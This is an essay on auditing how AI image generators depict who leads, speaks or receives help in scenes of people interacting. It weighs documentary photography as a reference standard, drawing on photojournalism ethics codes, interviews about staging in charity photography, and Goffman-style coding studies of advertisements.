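# Measuring how AI image generators depict people interacting, compared with documentary photography

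## What can be measured in a picture of people interacting?

An image generator, or text-to-image model, is an AI system that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many of these pictures look like photographs, and they now appear in news stories, textbooks and advertisements where editors would once have used photographs. Researchers who study social bias in these systems have mostly counted the people in the pictures by gender, age and skin tone. These counts leave out what the people are doing with one another. In a picture of a doctor, a nurse and a patient talking, for example, a count doesn't record who is speaking and who is listening. If a generator's pictures always showed the same sort of person speaking, they would influence how viewers think about hospitals. Measuring such interactions is harder than counting people, and it also requires a standard of comparison.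 Documentary photography is the obvious candidate, but documentary photographers have long selected, framed and sometimes staged their scenes.

### How a generator makes a picture

Developers train a generator on captioned pictures. They add random noise to each picture and train a neural network to remove it with the help of the caption, so that the network learns which shapes and colours go with which words. In *Lens*, the Microsoft Lens Team (2026) trained a fairly small generator on about 800 million pictures, after removing those that were blurred, were badly exposed or scored low on an automatic test of visual appeal. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, wrote the captions, which average 109 words. What such a generator learns about the word "nurse" therefore depends on which pictures passed the filters and which people GPT-4.1 labelled as nurses.

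The generator starts from noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt, seed and settings give the same picture again, while a new seed gives a different one. The broad arrangement seems to come first. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the generator's internal state partway through a 28-step run. At step 6 it could already answer questions about the position of things, the lighting and the viewpoint, and later steps improved those answers only a little. Its answers about clothing, hair and colour improved much more over the run, though some of that detail may have been present early in a form the language model could not read. Still, in a scene with three people, the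 positions of the bodies are probably settled before the clothes are.

Every prompt leaves details open. "A doctor, a nurse and a patient talking" doesn't specify the ages, the sexes, the room or who is speaking, but a realistic picture has to show something for each. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) notes that a writer in English can ask for "a boss addressing workers" without giving the boss a gender, and the system will probably fall back on correlations in its training data. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) attributes the way systems fill in missing details to these learned patterns and to the random noise. This does no harm when the missing detail is the colour of some flowers, but it matters more when professional roles default to men.

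In many current products, a language model first rewrites a short prompt into a long one, which the Lens team calls standard practice. That rewrite may specify that the doctor is a man before the generator starts. Specifying a detail in the prompt doesn't always work either. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, asked the generator Qwen-Image for "a mover helping with relocation" and got a man. When they asked for a woman mover, every picture they sampled still showed a man.

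Chance affects each image, so a single picture is weak evidence of a generator's tendencies. Identifying them requires running the same prompt with many seeds and examining the whole set.

### What a publisher vouches for

Several kinds of picture could show the conversation in the hospital room, and whoever publishes one vouches for something different in each case.

Documentary photographers record real people and events, often over weeks or years, and photojournalists do the same for the news. The sociologist Becker (2002) argued in *Visual evidence* that a photograph is always of someone or something specific. Nobody can photograph health care in general, only a particular doctor on a particular ward. Becker compares this evidence to an "existence" proof, because it assures the viewer that such a thing happens but leaves open how often. Daily photojournalism adds a name, a job and usually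 a quotation that a reader could check.

A stock photograph is a picture, usually posed, that an agency licenses for many unrelated uses. According to Getty Images' *Help center*, the agency's "creative" pictures are art-directed and come with the necessary releases from the models, while its editorial pictures show real people and events and come without releases. Shutterstock requires a signed release from every recognisable person in a picture licensed for commercial use (*What is the difference between commercial and editorial content*). So if the doctor, nurse and patient come from a commercial stock library, the agency vouches that three people agreed to the use of their likenesses, but the buyer need not care whether any of them has ever worked in a hospital. If the picture is editorial, the conversation took place but the agency holds no signed release, though the people shown may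 still have agreed.

A generated picture of people talking does not record a real conversation. PetaPixel's *A Necessary Critique of Fontcuberta’s Algorithmic Photography* (2026) explains that a camera records light from a real object, whereas a generator computes a likely-looking image from patterns in millions of earlier ones. In *The language of photography from certification of presence to certification of plausibility*, Gallo (2026) cites the French critic Roland Barthes, who called every photograph a "certificate of presence", meaning that the person in it once stood before the lens. Gallo argues that, for a generated picture, people can certify only that the scene could exist, and that viewers accept it because it fits what they already know.

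The philosopher Kendall Walton held that people literally see things through photographs, because what a photograph includes does not depend on what the photographer believed was there. *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (2025) extends part of that idea to image generators. If a user names a real person in the prompt, the result can resemble that person whatever the user believes about them. This argument has some force for pictures of well-known people, but little for a picture of an unnamed nurse who does not exist.

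### Four things to ask of the scene

A researcher can ask who appears in a picture, how it shows each person, what the people do to one another, and how it was made.

Suppose a picture shows a grey-haired man in a white coat, a young woman in scrubs and an old woman in a bed. A demographic count records who appears, by perceived gender, age or skin tone, and adds up the results over a set of pictures. The count uses perceived gender because, as the *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) explains, a generated picture shows only gender presentation and roles, never anyone's identity. Nothing in the picture labels the man as the doctor, so the coder infers his role from his coat. If a generator tended to put its women doctors in scrubs, a coder might record them as nurses, and the results would undercount women doctors.

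A stereotype is a widespread belief that ties a group to a trait or a role, such as the belief that doctors are men and nurses are women. Researchers can check that a stereotype exists by asking people. Dai and colleagues had twelve raters judge each of 100 associations from their benchmark, and the raters recognised a real stereotype in 76% of the judgments. Evidence of stereotyping in generated images is a skew across many pictures, since many doctors are men and a single picture of a male doctor is not enough. Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reported that Stable Diffusion can produce such a skew even when the prompt mentions identity.

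Once the prompt has fixed who appears, a count has nothing left to find, but the picture may still show a woman doctor differently from a man. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, call this depiction bias and define it with pairs of pictures. They ask for a man in a given job and for a woman in the same job, from the same seed, so that only the gender word differs. Then they compare the two on visual facts that the prompt left open:

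$$\beta_p = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\phi(x^{w}_{p,s}) - \phi(x^{m}_{p,s})\big]$$

Here $p$ is the occupation, $s$ the seed, $x^{w}$ and $x^{m}$ the pictures of the woman and the man, $\phi$ a list of facts such as pose, gaze, framing, held objects, expression and clothing, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ the average over seeds. The list leaves out hair length and beards, since the generator uses them to depict the requested woman or man. In the hospital scene, one entry of $\phi$ could be 1 if the doctor looks at the patient and 0 otherwise. If male doctors look at the patient in 90 of 100 pictures and female doctors in 60 of 100, the entry for gaze is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30. Camera height could be another entry. Hutchinson and colleagues mention that filmmakers use low viewing angles to make a subject look powerful.

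That definition concerns one person at a time. Role assignment describes what people do to one another, including who leads, helps, receives help or stands by. In the hospital room it covers who speaks, who examines whom, and whether the nurse takes part or looks on. Identifying roles in a still picture takes more judgment than identifying a coat, because a photograph has no sound and the viewer has to infer speech from an open mouth, a raised hand and where the others are looking. Becker (1998) writes that photographers regard a single image as ambiguous, and that news and advertising pictures usually avoid the problem by leaving out everything except the point. Researchers deal with this ambiguity by writing coding rules and checking whether independent coders agree.

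Looking at the picture cannot establish who was in the room, who asked them to stand there, or whether the patient agreed. In 1964 the art critic Marjorie Mann praised an exhibition of photographs of Walnut Grove, a small Californian town in apparent decline, as a simple and honest story. Becker recounts that when Mann drove there, she found a new bank building a hundred yards from the old one in the photographs, along with busy shops, well-kept houses and a new church. The photographers had invented nothing, but they had left things out, and an experienced critic could not tell that from the prints. Generated pictures add to the problem because viewers often cannot tell whether a camera was used at all. Gallo cites a 2023 benchmark by Lu and colleagues in which people misclassified 38.7% of the images.

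### Equal numbers, unequal parts

A set of pictures can show equal numbers of men and women in each occupation and still give them different roles in the interaction. Suppose 100 generated pictures of the hospital conversation each show one male and one female professional, and half of the patients are women. That makes 150 men and 150 women. The doctor is a woman in exactly 50 of the pictures. In all 100, however, the man is speaking, as the doctor explaining the diagnosis in half of them and as the nurse explaining the medicine in the rest, while the woman holds a clipboard and listens. An audit that compared only the numbers of men and women, or of male and female doctors, would find no difference, even though the man speaks in 100% of the pictures and an even split would be 50%.

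Some counting methods would exclude all 100 of the hospital pictures. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), for example, analysed nearly 2.3 million pictures of everyday situations in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, after filtering out those that showed people of different genders together. The filter suited their aim of finding the share of male and female pictures for each prompt.

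Two-person tests measure which person an image generator puts in which role. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024) uses prompts for two people in the same picture, one with more power in the organisation than the other. The researchers had to leave out a Stable Diffusion model because it failed to draw most of the two-person scenes. Such failures may be one reason why earlier audits kept to one person at a time. In medicine, *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, a study of generated hospital staff, notes that earlier work found imbalances of sex and ethnicity in several specialties, but that little information exists on whether the bias extends to professional hierarchy and roles.

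### Documentary practice as a standard

Suppose a careful audit has measured how often the man speaks, how often the nurse looks on, and how far a woman doctor's gaze differs from a man's. These measurements need a reference for comparison. Equality between groups is often a good one, but it misses problems that affect all groups equally. Depiction bias is zero when the generator shows men and women alike, even if every doctor ignores the patient and smiles at the camera. Official statistics may include the share of nurses who are women, but they do not usually record who talks at a bedside. The question is therefore how to measure the way generators depict people interacting, and whether photographs of real interactions can serve as the reference.

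There is a reasonable case that documentary photographs can show how people relate to one another. Documentary photographers go where people interact, many work under ethical codes that restrict staging, and some have made relationships their explicit subject. W. Eugene Smith, who photographed for *Life* magazine in the 1940s and 1950s, kept notes on which relationships a story still lacked. In remarks quoted in Magnum Photos' *W. Eugene Smith*, he describes noticing that no picture yet showed a certain relationship between a nurse-midwife and someone else, and asking what photograph would show it.

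Smith's best-known medical story also shows what is wrong with the standard. "Country Doctor" (1948) follows Ernest Ceriani, a real doctor treating real patients around Kremmling, Colorado. Smith spent four weeks there and became so familiar that Ceriani compared him to a doorknob. But *Life* came up with the idea during a national shortage of general practitioners, and had scripted the story and cast a suitable doctor before Smith was involved. Smith submitted 200 photographs, and the published layout left out a harrowing series on an 82-year-old man after a heart attack. Anyone who used the published story to measure how doctors and patients behaved in 1948 would also be measuring the editors' idea of a heroic doctor.

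Anthropologists regard selection as a normal part of photography. *Photography* (Luvaas, 2022), a survey of their work, describes a photograph as the selective and edited truth of one person in one position at one moment, and borrows the term "image brokers" for the commissioners and editors who decide which pictures the public sees. If nurses are shown speaking less often in a generated set than in a documentary one, the generator may be at fault, or the brokers may have preferred pictures of nurses speaking. A match between the two sets could also mean that both share the same bias, because generators learn from existing pictures.

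Becker's criticism of Walnut Grove suggests a way to limit the damage. He treats the exhibition as a sampling error, in which the photographers chose what to shoot and show to fit a romantic idea. He contrasts it with *A Seventh Man*, a book on migrant workers in Europe by the writer John Berger and the photographer Jean Mohr. Its pictures come from many places and follow the workers through many stages, from the village to the medical inspection to the factory, so it is hard to imagine that pictures taken just down the street would contradict them. A documentary reference for the hospital scene would need the same breadth, with pictures from many wards by several photographers, and some record of what the editors rejected.

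## What rules do documentary photographers follow, and how far do they keep them?

Pictures taken by several photographers in many wards would still make a poor reference if the photographers had told the nurses where to stand. Professional bodies have rules against this, and rules on stereotypes, dignity and captions. If photographers followed them, a researcher could trust that the people in a reference photograph were behaving much as they would have anyway. The rules could also serve as a checklist for generated pictures, although some apply only to a person with a camera.

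### What the codes require

The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), an American professional body for news photographers, has a code of ethics that its Best of Photojournalism contest reprints in *Visual Integrity*. The code requires photographers to represent people accurately and comprehensively, provide context, and avoid stereotyping individuals and groups. They must treat everyone with respect and dignity and give special consideration to vulnerable people. They may not pay their subjects, and while taking pictures they may not intentionally alter or influence events. They should also resist photo opportunities staged by others.

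The contest turns these principles into detailed rules. Entrants may not add, move or remove objects, bring together people who would not normally be in that place, tell anyone what to wear, or ask anyone to repeat a past action for the camera. Afterwards they may correct colours and remove dust spots, but turning a grey sky blue counts as manipulation. Judges who doubt a picture can demand the original camera file.

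World Press Photo, which runs an international contest for photojournalism and documentary photography, has many similar rules. In its *Code of ethics* for the 2026 contest, it asks entrants to avoid reinforcing stereotypes, protect the dignity of the people they photograph, write accurate captions and be aware of how their own presence affects a scene. The code also has clauses on consent, which are relevant to the later discussion of pictures of invented people.

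Best of Photojournalism forbids re-enactment, but World Press Photo accepts it if it serves a clear purpose and the caption discloses it. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation* defines staging as arranging something to mislead the audience, so the photographer's intention and the caption both matter. If a nurse and a patient repeated their conversation for the camera, the picture would break Best of Photojournalism's rules, but World Press Photo could accept it with an honest caption. Both contests let photographers pose people for portraits, as long as the result doesn't pass for a candid scene.

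These rules bind people who enter contests or accept the association's code. They also have some wider influence. The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited* reports that photo agencies often align themselves with World Press Photo's principles.

### What newsrooms allow a generator to do

World Press Photo planned to accept generated images in its Open Format category but reversed the decision in November 2023 after photographers objected, according to PetaPixel's *World Press Photo Contest Backtracks on AI After Photographer Backlash* (2023). Under the 2026 rules, entrants must make every picture in the Singles, Stories and Long-Term Projects categories with a camera, and any use of a generator, even to fill in part of a frame, disqualifies the entry. The rules allow limited use of tools that reduce noise, adjust levels or select objects, but they ban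 AI enlargers such as Adobe Super Resolution because these add information the camera never recorded.

The big news agencies take nearly the same position. The Associated Press's August 2023 guidance bars staff from using generative AI to add or remove anything in a photograph. The agency also won't transmit generated images that it suspects or knows to be false depictions of reality, unless the image is an illustration that is itself the subject of a story and is clearly labeled. AP revised its AI guidelines in July 2026. *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (MediaPost, 2026), which summarizes the revision, lists tasks such as research, translation and headline writing, all subject to review by a journalist, and mentions no change to the rules on pictures.

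Reuters has an equally firm rule for news. Press Gazette's *News agency bosses Reuters and PA explain differing red line* quotes its editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, telling a Society of Editors conference, "We do not generate any visuals, video, or pictures from AI". Its marketing is less restricted. Marketing-Interactive describes a Reuters advertising film that combines generated scenes with the agency's own footage to promote its refusal to generate news images.

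It is becoming harder for photographers to tell editing from generating. In November 2026 *The New York Times* told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. According to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), the newspaper's email warned that the program uses AI "in ways that may not be apparent to users" and could leave a label in the file identifying the photograph as AI-generated. Adobe's apps add such labels automatically when a photographer uses certain generative tools, and users can't turn them off. A photograph of a real conversation could therefore carry a machine-readable label that most people would take to mean the conversation never happened.

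Smaller publications are less strict. DW Innovation's *The visual AI revolution that isn't yet* mentions that the *Manila Bulletin*, a Philippine newspaper, illustrated a 2025 sports story with a generated, comic-style picture although real photographs were available. The Reynolds Journalism Institute, which advises American newsrooms, suggests crediting the generator by name and explaining why the newsroom used it, but acknowledges that the explanation is not standard practice.

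Labelling AI-generated news images may not restore the trust a publisher loses by using them. In *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, an online experiment with 1,171 people, Li and Lu (2026) found that generated images lowered trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, whatever kind of disclosure came with them. Readers reacted somewhat better when the publisher said it used the images to protect victims' privacy than when it said it used them to save money.

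### Where someone could check each rule

These rules cover what a viewer can see, what happened between photographer and subject, and what the publisher prints beside the picture. A generated picture has a visible scene and may have a caption, but it involves no encounter between a photographer and a subject.

| Rule | What a checker needs | For a generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid stereotypes | A set of pictures | Applies: compare many seeds of one prompt |
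| Show people with dignity | The picture, and viewers who know the setting | Applies to what is visible |
| Give context | The picture and its caption | Applies in part: a coder can record how much of the surroundings the frame shows |
| Do not stage or interfere | A witness, or the photographer's own account | No counterpart |
| Do not alter the picture | The file as the camera recorded it | No counterpart |
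| Write an accurate caption | The published page | Becomes a label naming the generator |

Asking for a scene does not by itself make a generated picture staged. Staging interferes with an event that would otherwise have gone differently, and a generated conversation has no real event behind it to interfere with. World Press Photo's definition of staging also involves misleading the audience, and whether a generated picture does that depends on how the publisher presents it.

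The missing encounter matters when a researcher compares the two kinds of picture, because nobody can tell from a photograph alone whether the photographer followed the rules that make it useful as a reference. News agencies check by other means. According to the agency's own account on ThePrint, Reuters journalists sort through hundreds of photographs and videos from the public every day and may validate and publish about a dozen. A researcher who downloads ten thousand pictures captioned "nurse with patient" has not checked them in this way.

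### What happens on assignment

For *Assembling a global health image*, Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2024) interviewed 29 photographers who work for health charities and international agencies about how they make such pictures. The video calls took place between March and July 2023 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers had approached more than 100 photographers through their own contacts, web searches and referrals. All 29 had worked in the Global South (broadly, the poorer and formerly colonised countries). Twelve came from there, 12 were white and 11 were women. Alenichev did all the interviews and sorted the transcripts into themes, with advice from colleagues in fields that included visual anthropology.

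Many of the photographers described changing the scenes they photographed, and some staged them outright. One, documenting a vaccination project for a client who wanted no crying children, asked the vaccinators to wait until the pictures were done. Another saw nothing wrong with asking a nurse to play a patient, reasoning that this was advertising and that American clients did the same. Others asked people to re-enact a routine. One photographer, who identified first as a journalist, would have people perform an activity on a Tuesday that they normally did on another day, and considered the picture accurate because the activity was part of their routine.

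The researchers use "enhancement" for smaller changes, such as having someone remove a bucket or asking a subject to look at the camera. Small changes can still mislead. One photographer took pictures in a rural hospital in Central Asia where people wore surgical masks because the hospital had no N95 masks, which fit more closely. The commissioning organisation rejected the pictures because of the surgical masks, so the photographer began bringing N95 masks and handing them out. Anyone who later used those pictures to study infection control in rural clinics would see the masks the organisation considered correct rather than the ones the clinics normally used.

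All of this would break the Best of Photojournalism rules, and doing it without disclosure would break World Press Photo's. But most of it was not news photography. A relative of the photographer on the vaccination project, who had worked as a consultant for a major international organisation, advised thinking of the job as "corporate photography". The interviews therefore show that pictures which look like photojournalism, often by people with a background in it, come out of commissions that the codes don't govern, rather than that photojournalists routinely ignore their codes. One reason for working this way was that clients might allow a day or two, sometimes only a few hours, for work that the photographers thought needed days or weeks.

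Like a photograph in Becker's account, the interviews by Alenichev and colleagues show that these things happen but not how common they are. They report what "numerous" or "several" photographers said without giving counts, and they acknowledge that people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk. They add that marketing photographers and communications teams might describe the work differently, and they leave the experiences of the people in the pictures to future studies.

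Some of the staging came from attempts to follow a good rule. Critics had attacked health charities for "poverty porn", pictures that dwell on suffering and nakedness, and for "white saviour" pictures, which put a foreign helper at the centre of a crowd of children. The charities responded by asking for images of empowerment, with healthy, smiling people in difficult surroundings. One communications officer had guidelines on what empowered women should look like. The photographer was willing to lower the camera angle slightly for portraits, but pointed out that women doing needlework would prick their fingers if they gazed at the sky. Another photographer said such a portrait takes a dark filter, a flash, a blurred background, and space at the sides for text. Many photographers found this style as dehumanising as the ones it had replaced.

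Tests for depiction bias compare visual details such as camera height and gaze. If a test looks only at the finished picture and its reference photographs come from a charity's library, it may be measuring the charity's guidelines. For example, the women in the photographs may look confidently upwards because the guidelines call for it, and a generator that imitated the photographs well would score highly for dignity.

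### The brief and the prompt

Many of these pictures begin with a brief, a document in which the client describes the pictures it wants. Alenichev and colleagues argue that briefs have become "powerful carriers of stereotypes". On that account, a brief works much like a prompt, because someone far from the scene describes a picture they already have in mind and the photographer or image generator fills in what is missing.

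The West African photographer who had to find baobab trees had a client of this sort. The client sent a photograph of Madagascar's baobabs, which look different from those on the African mainland. The photographer replied that the client could either use AI or pay for a trip to Madagascar. World Press Photo asks entrants to consider whether their work repeats well-known examples, but this client wanted the photographer to repeat an existing picture.

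Another photographer went to a refugee camp in East Africa to take pictures for a campaign on malnutrition, and found only five malnourished babies on the wards, which was normal for the camp. The client said to choose the "best looking baby" and build a story around that child. The photographer refused and proposed a story about Somali refugees whom the overcrowded camp could not admit. The client replied that Somalis were not very likeable. After this, the photographer stopped working for charities for years.

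Unlike a generator responding to a prompt, the photographer could look at the ward and discover that the brief was wrong. A generator given the same request would probably have produced a malnourished baby, and the client could not have learned from the image that the camp had no unusual hunger. Photographers can also argue with the client, though they don't always succeed. When a young West African photographer declined to take the usual pictures of starving children, the organisation sent someone else to take them.

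So an archive partly reflects the briefs that nobody managed to change. One photographer found work from West Africa illustrating a campaign on the other side of the continent, and believed this happened because audiences can't tell the difference. Another, from South East Asia, said that commissions with so many instructions often amounted to making stock images. This weakens the distinction between documentary and stock photographs in an audit, since a staged clinic scene from a charity's library may reach a researcher labelled as documentary.

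### What documentary photographers make of generated pictures

Photographers who work on long projects with one community tend to care less about neutrality than the codes suggest. Martinez, Caramiaux and Fdili Alaoui (2025), in *Generative AI in Documentary Photography*, interviewed six such photographers, all mid- or late-career and based in the United States. None had used an image generator. To start the discussion, the researchers showed them *Exhibit A-i: The Refugee Account*, a project that uses generated pictures to illustrate testimony from people Australia had held in offshore detention centres, where nobody could photograph conditions at the time.

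The photographers mostly disliked the pictures, and one of their objections bears directly on how generators depict interaction. In one testimony, a refugee waits all day at a police station to report a beating, until the officer says his shift is about to end. The generated illustration shows a policeman and another person. One photographer called it "purely literal" because it conveyed nothing of the long wait or the exhaustion of someone nobody attends to. A demographic count would find both people present, and the picture might well pass a check against the prompt, even though it doesn't show the relation between them.

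Others found the pictures clichéd and said that the blurred backgrounds hid information from the viewer. One photographer wanted to believe the testimony but found that the images undermined it. Another feared that readers who saw through the pictures would dismiss the whole story, and cited the lasting damage to *National Geographic* from altering a cover photograph.

They were more hopeful about generators used by the people whose stories they tell. Someone could show an experience that no camera recorded, protect a child's identity, or counter an archive kept only by the stronger side. This fits how several of them already work. They admired Adam Ferguson's project *Migrantes*, in which Ferguson sets up the frame and the person being photographed decides when to take the picture. They also mentioned Charlotte Schmitz, who gave the women she had photographed their portraits to decorate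 with nail polish.

Such methods give people a say in how they appear, which serves the rule on dignity, but they fit badly with the rules on interference and alteration. Nail polish on a print, for example, adds something to the picture, which the World Press Photo rules treat as manipulation. Martinez and colleagues describe documentary photography as a spectrum, from strict photojournalism to the work of photographers who alter images, recreate scenes or mix in fiction if it serves the story. Photographers at both ends call their work documentary.

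Six interviews are too few to show what the profession thinks, and the choice of *Exhibit A-i* probably shaped the answers, since its pictures illustrate the kind of testimony where a false image does the most damage. The photographers were also judging only the generators used for that project, and newer systems may avoid the odd lighting and body proportions they noticed. Better rendering is less likely to fix the complaint about the police station, because the description of the scene left out how long the man had waited and what the wait had done to him.

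### Which rules can become measurements

The rule against stereotyping is the easiest to turn into a measurement, because it concerns patterns. A researcher can run one prompt with many seeds, record who leads and who receives help, and compare the totals with a reference. The rule on context allows a more limited measurement, in which coders note whether the background is sharp, whether other people appear, and whether anything in the frame identifies the place. Background sharpness is worth recording because both the empowerment portraits and the *Exhibit A-i* pictures rely on blurred backgrounds.

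Dignity is harder to judge, even though viewers can see signs of it. For *Equitable imagery in global health*, Cardoso Pinto, Koch and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 photographers, academics, health workers and charity staff, and surveyed 18 teenagers on a photography course in Khayelitsha, a township in Cape Town. One interviewee said that the way someone takes a photograph can make it dignified or undignified. Another argued that a picture that is a problem in a medical setting might work in a gallery that invites criticism of it. Some said that even local photographers reproduce stereotypes because they expect them to sell to Western audiences. A coder's nationality therefore doesn't guarantee good judgment.

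Interviewees also warned that overly prescriptive guidance produces artificial pictures, and one said strict rules can favour what is socially acceptable over reality. The study was small, its participants volunteered, and it did not directly capture the views of the funders and commissioners who write the briefs, but its findings agree with what the photographers told Alenichev. A fixed list of dignified features would encourage the same staging that the empowerment guidelines did. Cardoso Pinto and colleagues recommend that image-makers and communities write briefs together and jointly review pictures before publication. The equivalent for an audit would be to have people from the depicted setting help write the codebook and judge some of the pictures.

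Researchers can use the rules on staging and interference to decide which photographs belong in the reference set, but not to measure generated pictures. One of Alenichev's interviewees described a cholera ward where a media crew asked a mother to take her child in her arms, or to brush the hair from the child's eyes again. The photographer defended this as faking a tender moment without faking the cholera. That defence is reasonable for a reader who wants to know whether there is an outbreak, since the disease, the ward and the mother were all real. It doesn't help a researcher studying how people care for one another in hospital, because the crew asked for the very gesture being studied.

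A documentary photograph can be partly staged and still accurate in other respects, but an audit of interaction depends on the details that photographers and their clients are most inclined to arrange. A researcher building a reference for the hospital scene should record the brief, the time the photographer spent on the ward and any directions given to the people shown, and count the directed pictures separately. If a charity's library can't supply that information, it would be safer to treat its pictures as posed.

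## How do researchers code social relations in photographs?

Even if a charity's library supplies the brief and the photographer's directions for every picture, a researcher still has to decide what each picture shows. A nurse's hand on a patient's arm could be giving comfort, helping the patient sit up or taking a pulse. Some anthropologists dealt with this by keeping their photographs with notes they took on the spot. Sociologists and media researchers mostly work with published pictures that come without notes, so they use content analysis, in which they define categories in a codebook, sort a sample of pictures into them and count the results.

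### Photographs with field notes

In 1936 the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead went to Bali to study how Balinese children learn to behave like Balinese adults. They brought 75 rolls of film for a two-year stay and used three on the first day, according to Psychocultural Cinema's *Mead's Use of Film*, which draws on an interview with their daughter. They took about 25,000 still photographs in all. Their book *Balinese Character* (1942) contains 759 of them, which they arranged by theme, according to the Library of Congress's *Margaret Mead*.

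Bateson took the photographs while Mead wrote notes, because a photographer looking through the viewfinder saw much less of the scene than someone with a notebook. Their Balinese secretary, I Made Kaler, sometimes came along to interview the parents or write down conversations. Bateson and Mead worked fast and almost at random, since they had found that choosing particular gestures in advance spoiled the record. Mead considered a photographic sequence "almost valueless without a verbal account of what occurred".

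*Global Methodologies* discusses a photographic sequence of a dancing lesson in which the teacher moves the pupil's body through the correct positions. A single frame could look like an adult restraining a child, but the neighbouring frames and the caption show that it is teaching.

Field notes help explain what each picture means, but they don't prevent a researcher from choosing pictures that suit a theory. Bateson and Mead picked Bali because footage from the island suggested a personality type that already interested them, and they published about 3% of their photographs. *Multiplicity of Balinese Characters* (2003) argues that Bateson and Mead seem to have fitted their conclusions to their original hypothesis. Notes like Mead's don't replace a record of the rejected pictures. The closest equivalent to such notes for a generated picture is the prompt, which records only what the user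 asked for.

### Goffman's six categories

The sociologist Erving Goffman had no field notes for the pictures he studied in *Gender Commercials* (1976), better known as the book *Gender Advertisements*. He collected the pictures, mostly advertisements, from newspapers and magazines and grouped them by how the men and women were posed. An advertiser has to tell a story at a glance, with one or two pictures of strangers. Goffman argued that advertisers do this by exaggerating the poses and positions people already use in everyday life to show how they relate to one another.

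| Category | What a coder can look for | What Goffman thought it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size | One person is taller or broader than another | Greater authority or rank |
| Feminine touch | Fingers trace, cradle or barely touch an object or the person's own body, without gripping or using it | Something delicate and precious |
| Function ranking | One person directs or instructs while another follows, watches or receives help | Who is in charge |
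| The family | Mother and daughter stand close, as do father and son, or the father stands slightly apart | Family bonds, and protection from a distance |
| Ritualization of subordination | A person lies or sits lower than others, bends a knee, tilts the head or clowns | Deference |
| Licensed withdrawal | A person covers the face, gazes into space or peers from behind someone | Reliance on others to stay alert |

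These tests are misleading when applied to the hospital room. The patient lies lower than everyone else, which counts as subordination, but patients lie down because they are ill. A coder would learn more from comparing male and female patients, or from noting whether the doctor sits down to talk.

Goffman acknowledged that his pictures were not a representative sample. He used them to discover and present patterns, without claiming to prove how common those patterns were. He also warned that the larger a collection is, the more easily an analyst can find examples of whatever they already believe. This matters more with an image generator, because anyone can keep producing pictures until some fit their view. An audit should therefore fix the prompts and the number of seeds beforehand and report every picture.

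Two of Goffman's ideas carry over well to generated pictures. One is to imagine the sexes switched and see whether the result looks odd. Chakraborty and colleagues come close to doing this when they generate paired pictures from the same seed. The other is that advertisers cast two contrasting roles, regardless of who fills them. Goffman concluded this after noticing that women in advertisements took up "feminine" poses beside other women as well as beside men. A coder should therefore identify the roles before recording who fills them, since two women in a picture may still be a leader and a helper.

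Goffman also remarked that advertising agencies usually thought a real nurse in a real hospital wasn't typical enough to represent nurses. A generator trained on advertising pictures would reproduce the agencies' idea of a typical nurse.

### What later counts found

Goffman did not count how often his categories appeared in advertisements, but later researchers did. A 1991 study examined more than 1,000 advertisements from six American magazines, including *Good Housekeeping*, *Time* and *Sports Illustrated*. Feminine touch and ritualization of subordination appeared fairly often, licensed withdrawal sometimes, and relative size, function ranking and the family very rarely. In *Images of Men and Women in Mobile Phone Advertisements*, Döring and Pöschl (2006) also found that feminine touch was still widespread, while function ranking had declined since Goffman's time.

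The three rare categories are the ones that describe relations between people. *Gender models* (Kuipers, van der Laan and Arfini, 2016) reviewed the research and found that counts generally supported the categories about individual poses better than the relational ones, so later researchers concentrated on poses. For example, a codebook entry by Döring (2022) gives agreement figures for touch, posture and gaze, all from a study of 500 Instagram selfies, but none for relative size or function ranking, which need at least two people in the picture. According to the entry, nobody had yet adapted the family category for counting.

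A low count is a poor reason to drop a category. Function ranking can appear only in pictures where two people are doing something together, so a magazine that mostly shows models alone will contain little of it, even if men consistently take charge in the remaining pictures. The useful figure is the share of men among those in charge, counted only in pictures where someone is in charge.

In *Fifty Years of Advertising Images*, Mager and Helgeson (2010) coded 7,912 portrayals of people in 3,212 advertisements. The advertisements came from issues of seven high-circulation American magazines, taken at five-year intervals from 1950 to 2000. They coded a person as playing the "executive role" if that person guided, instructed or even fed another.

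| Average rate per advertisement | 1950–1960 | 1965–1980 | 1985–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in the executive role | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| Women in the executive role | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Men receiving instruction | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Women receiving instruction | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

The gap between men and women in these figures shrank because advertisers showed fewer scenes in which anyone directed anyone else. Women's rate in the executive role also fell, though the decline was not statistically significant. Men took the role twice as often as women in the earliest period and three times as often in the last. Mager and Helgeson read the figures as a trend towards equality, and an audit of generated pictures could make the same mistake if a new model simply drew fewer scenes with a leader.

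Posture moved the other way, as the rate at which women appeared in subordinate poses or received support rose from 0.211 per advertisement in the earliest period to 0.321 in the last. Women also remained more likely than men to look withdrawn from the scene. Coding only roles would have shown progress and missed the decline in how women were posed. The study used a convenience sample of popular magazines, so neither result describes American advertising as a whole.

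### Who looks at whom in *National Geographic*

Advertisements are posed, like most stock photographs. The anthropologist Catherine Lutz and the sociologist Jane Collins studied *National Geographic*'s pictures of non-Western people, which are closer to documentary photography. For *Reading National Geographic* (1993), they coded about 600 photographs published between 1950 and 1986 for features such as colour, pose, framing and vantage point. They also interviewed the magazine's staff and asked readers what they saw in the photographs.

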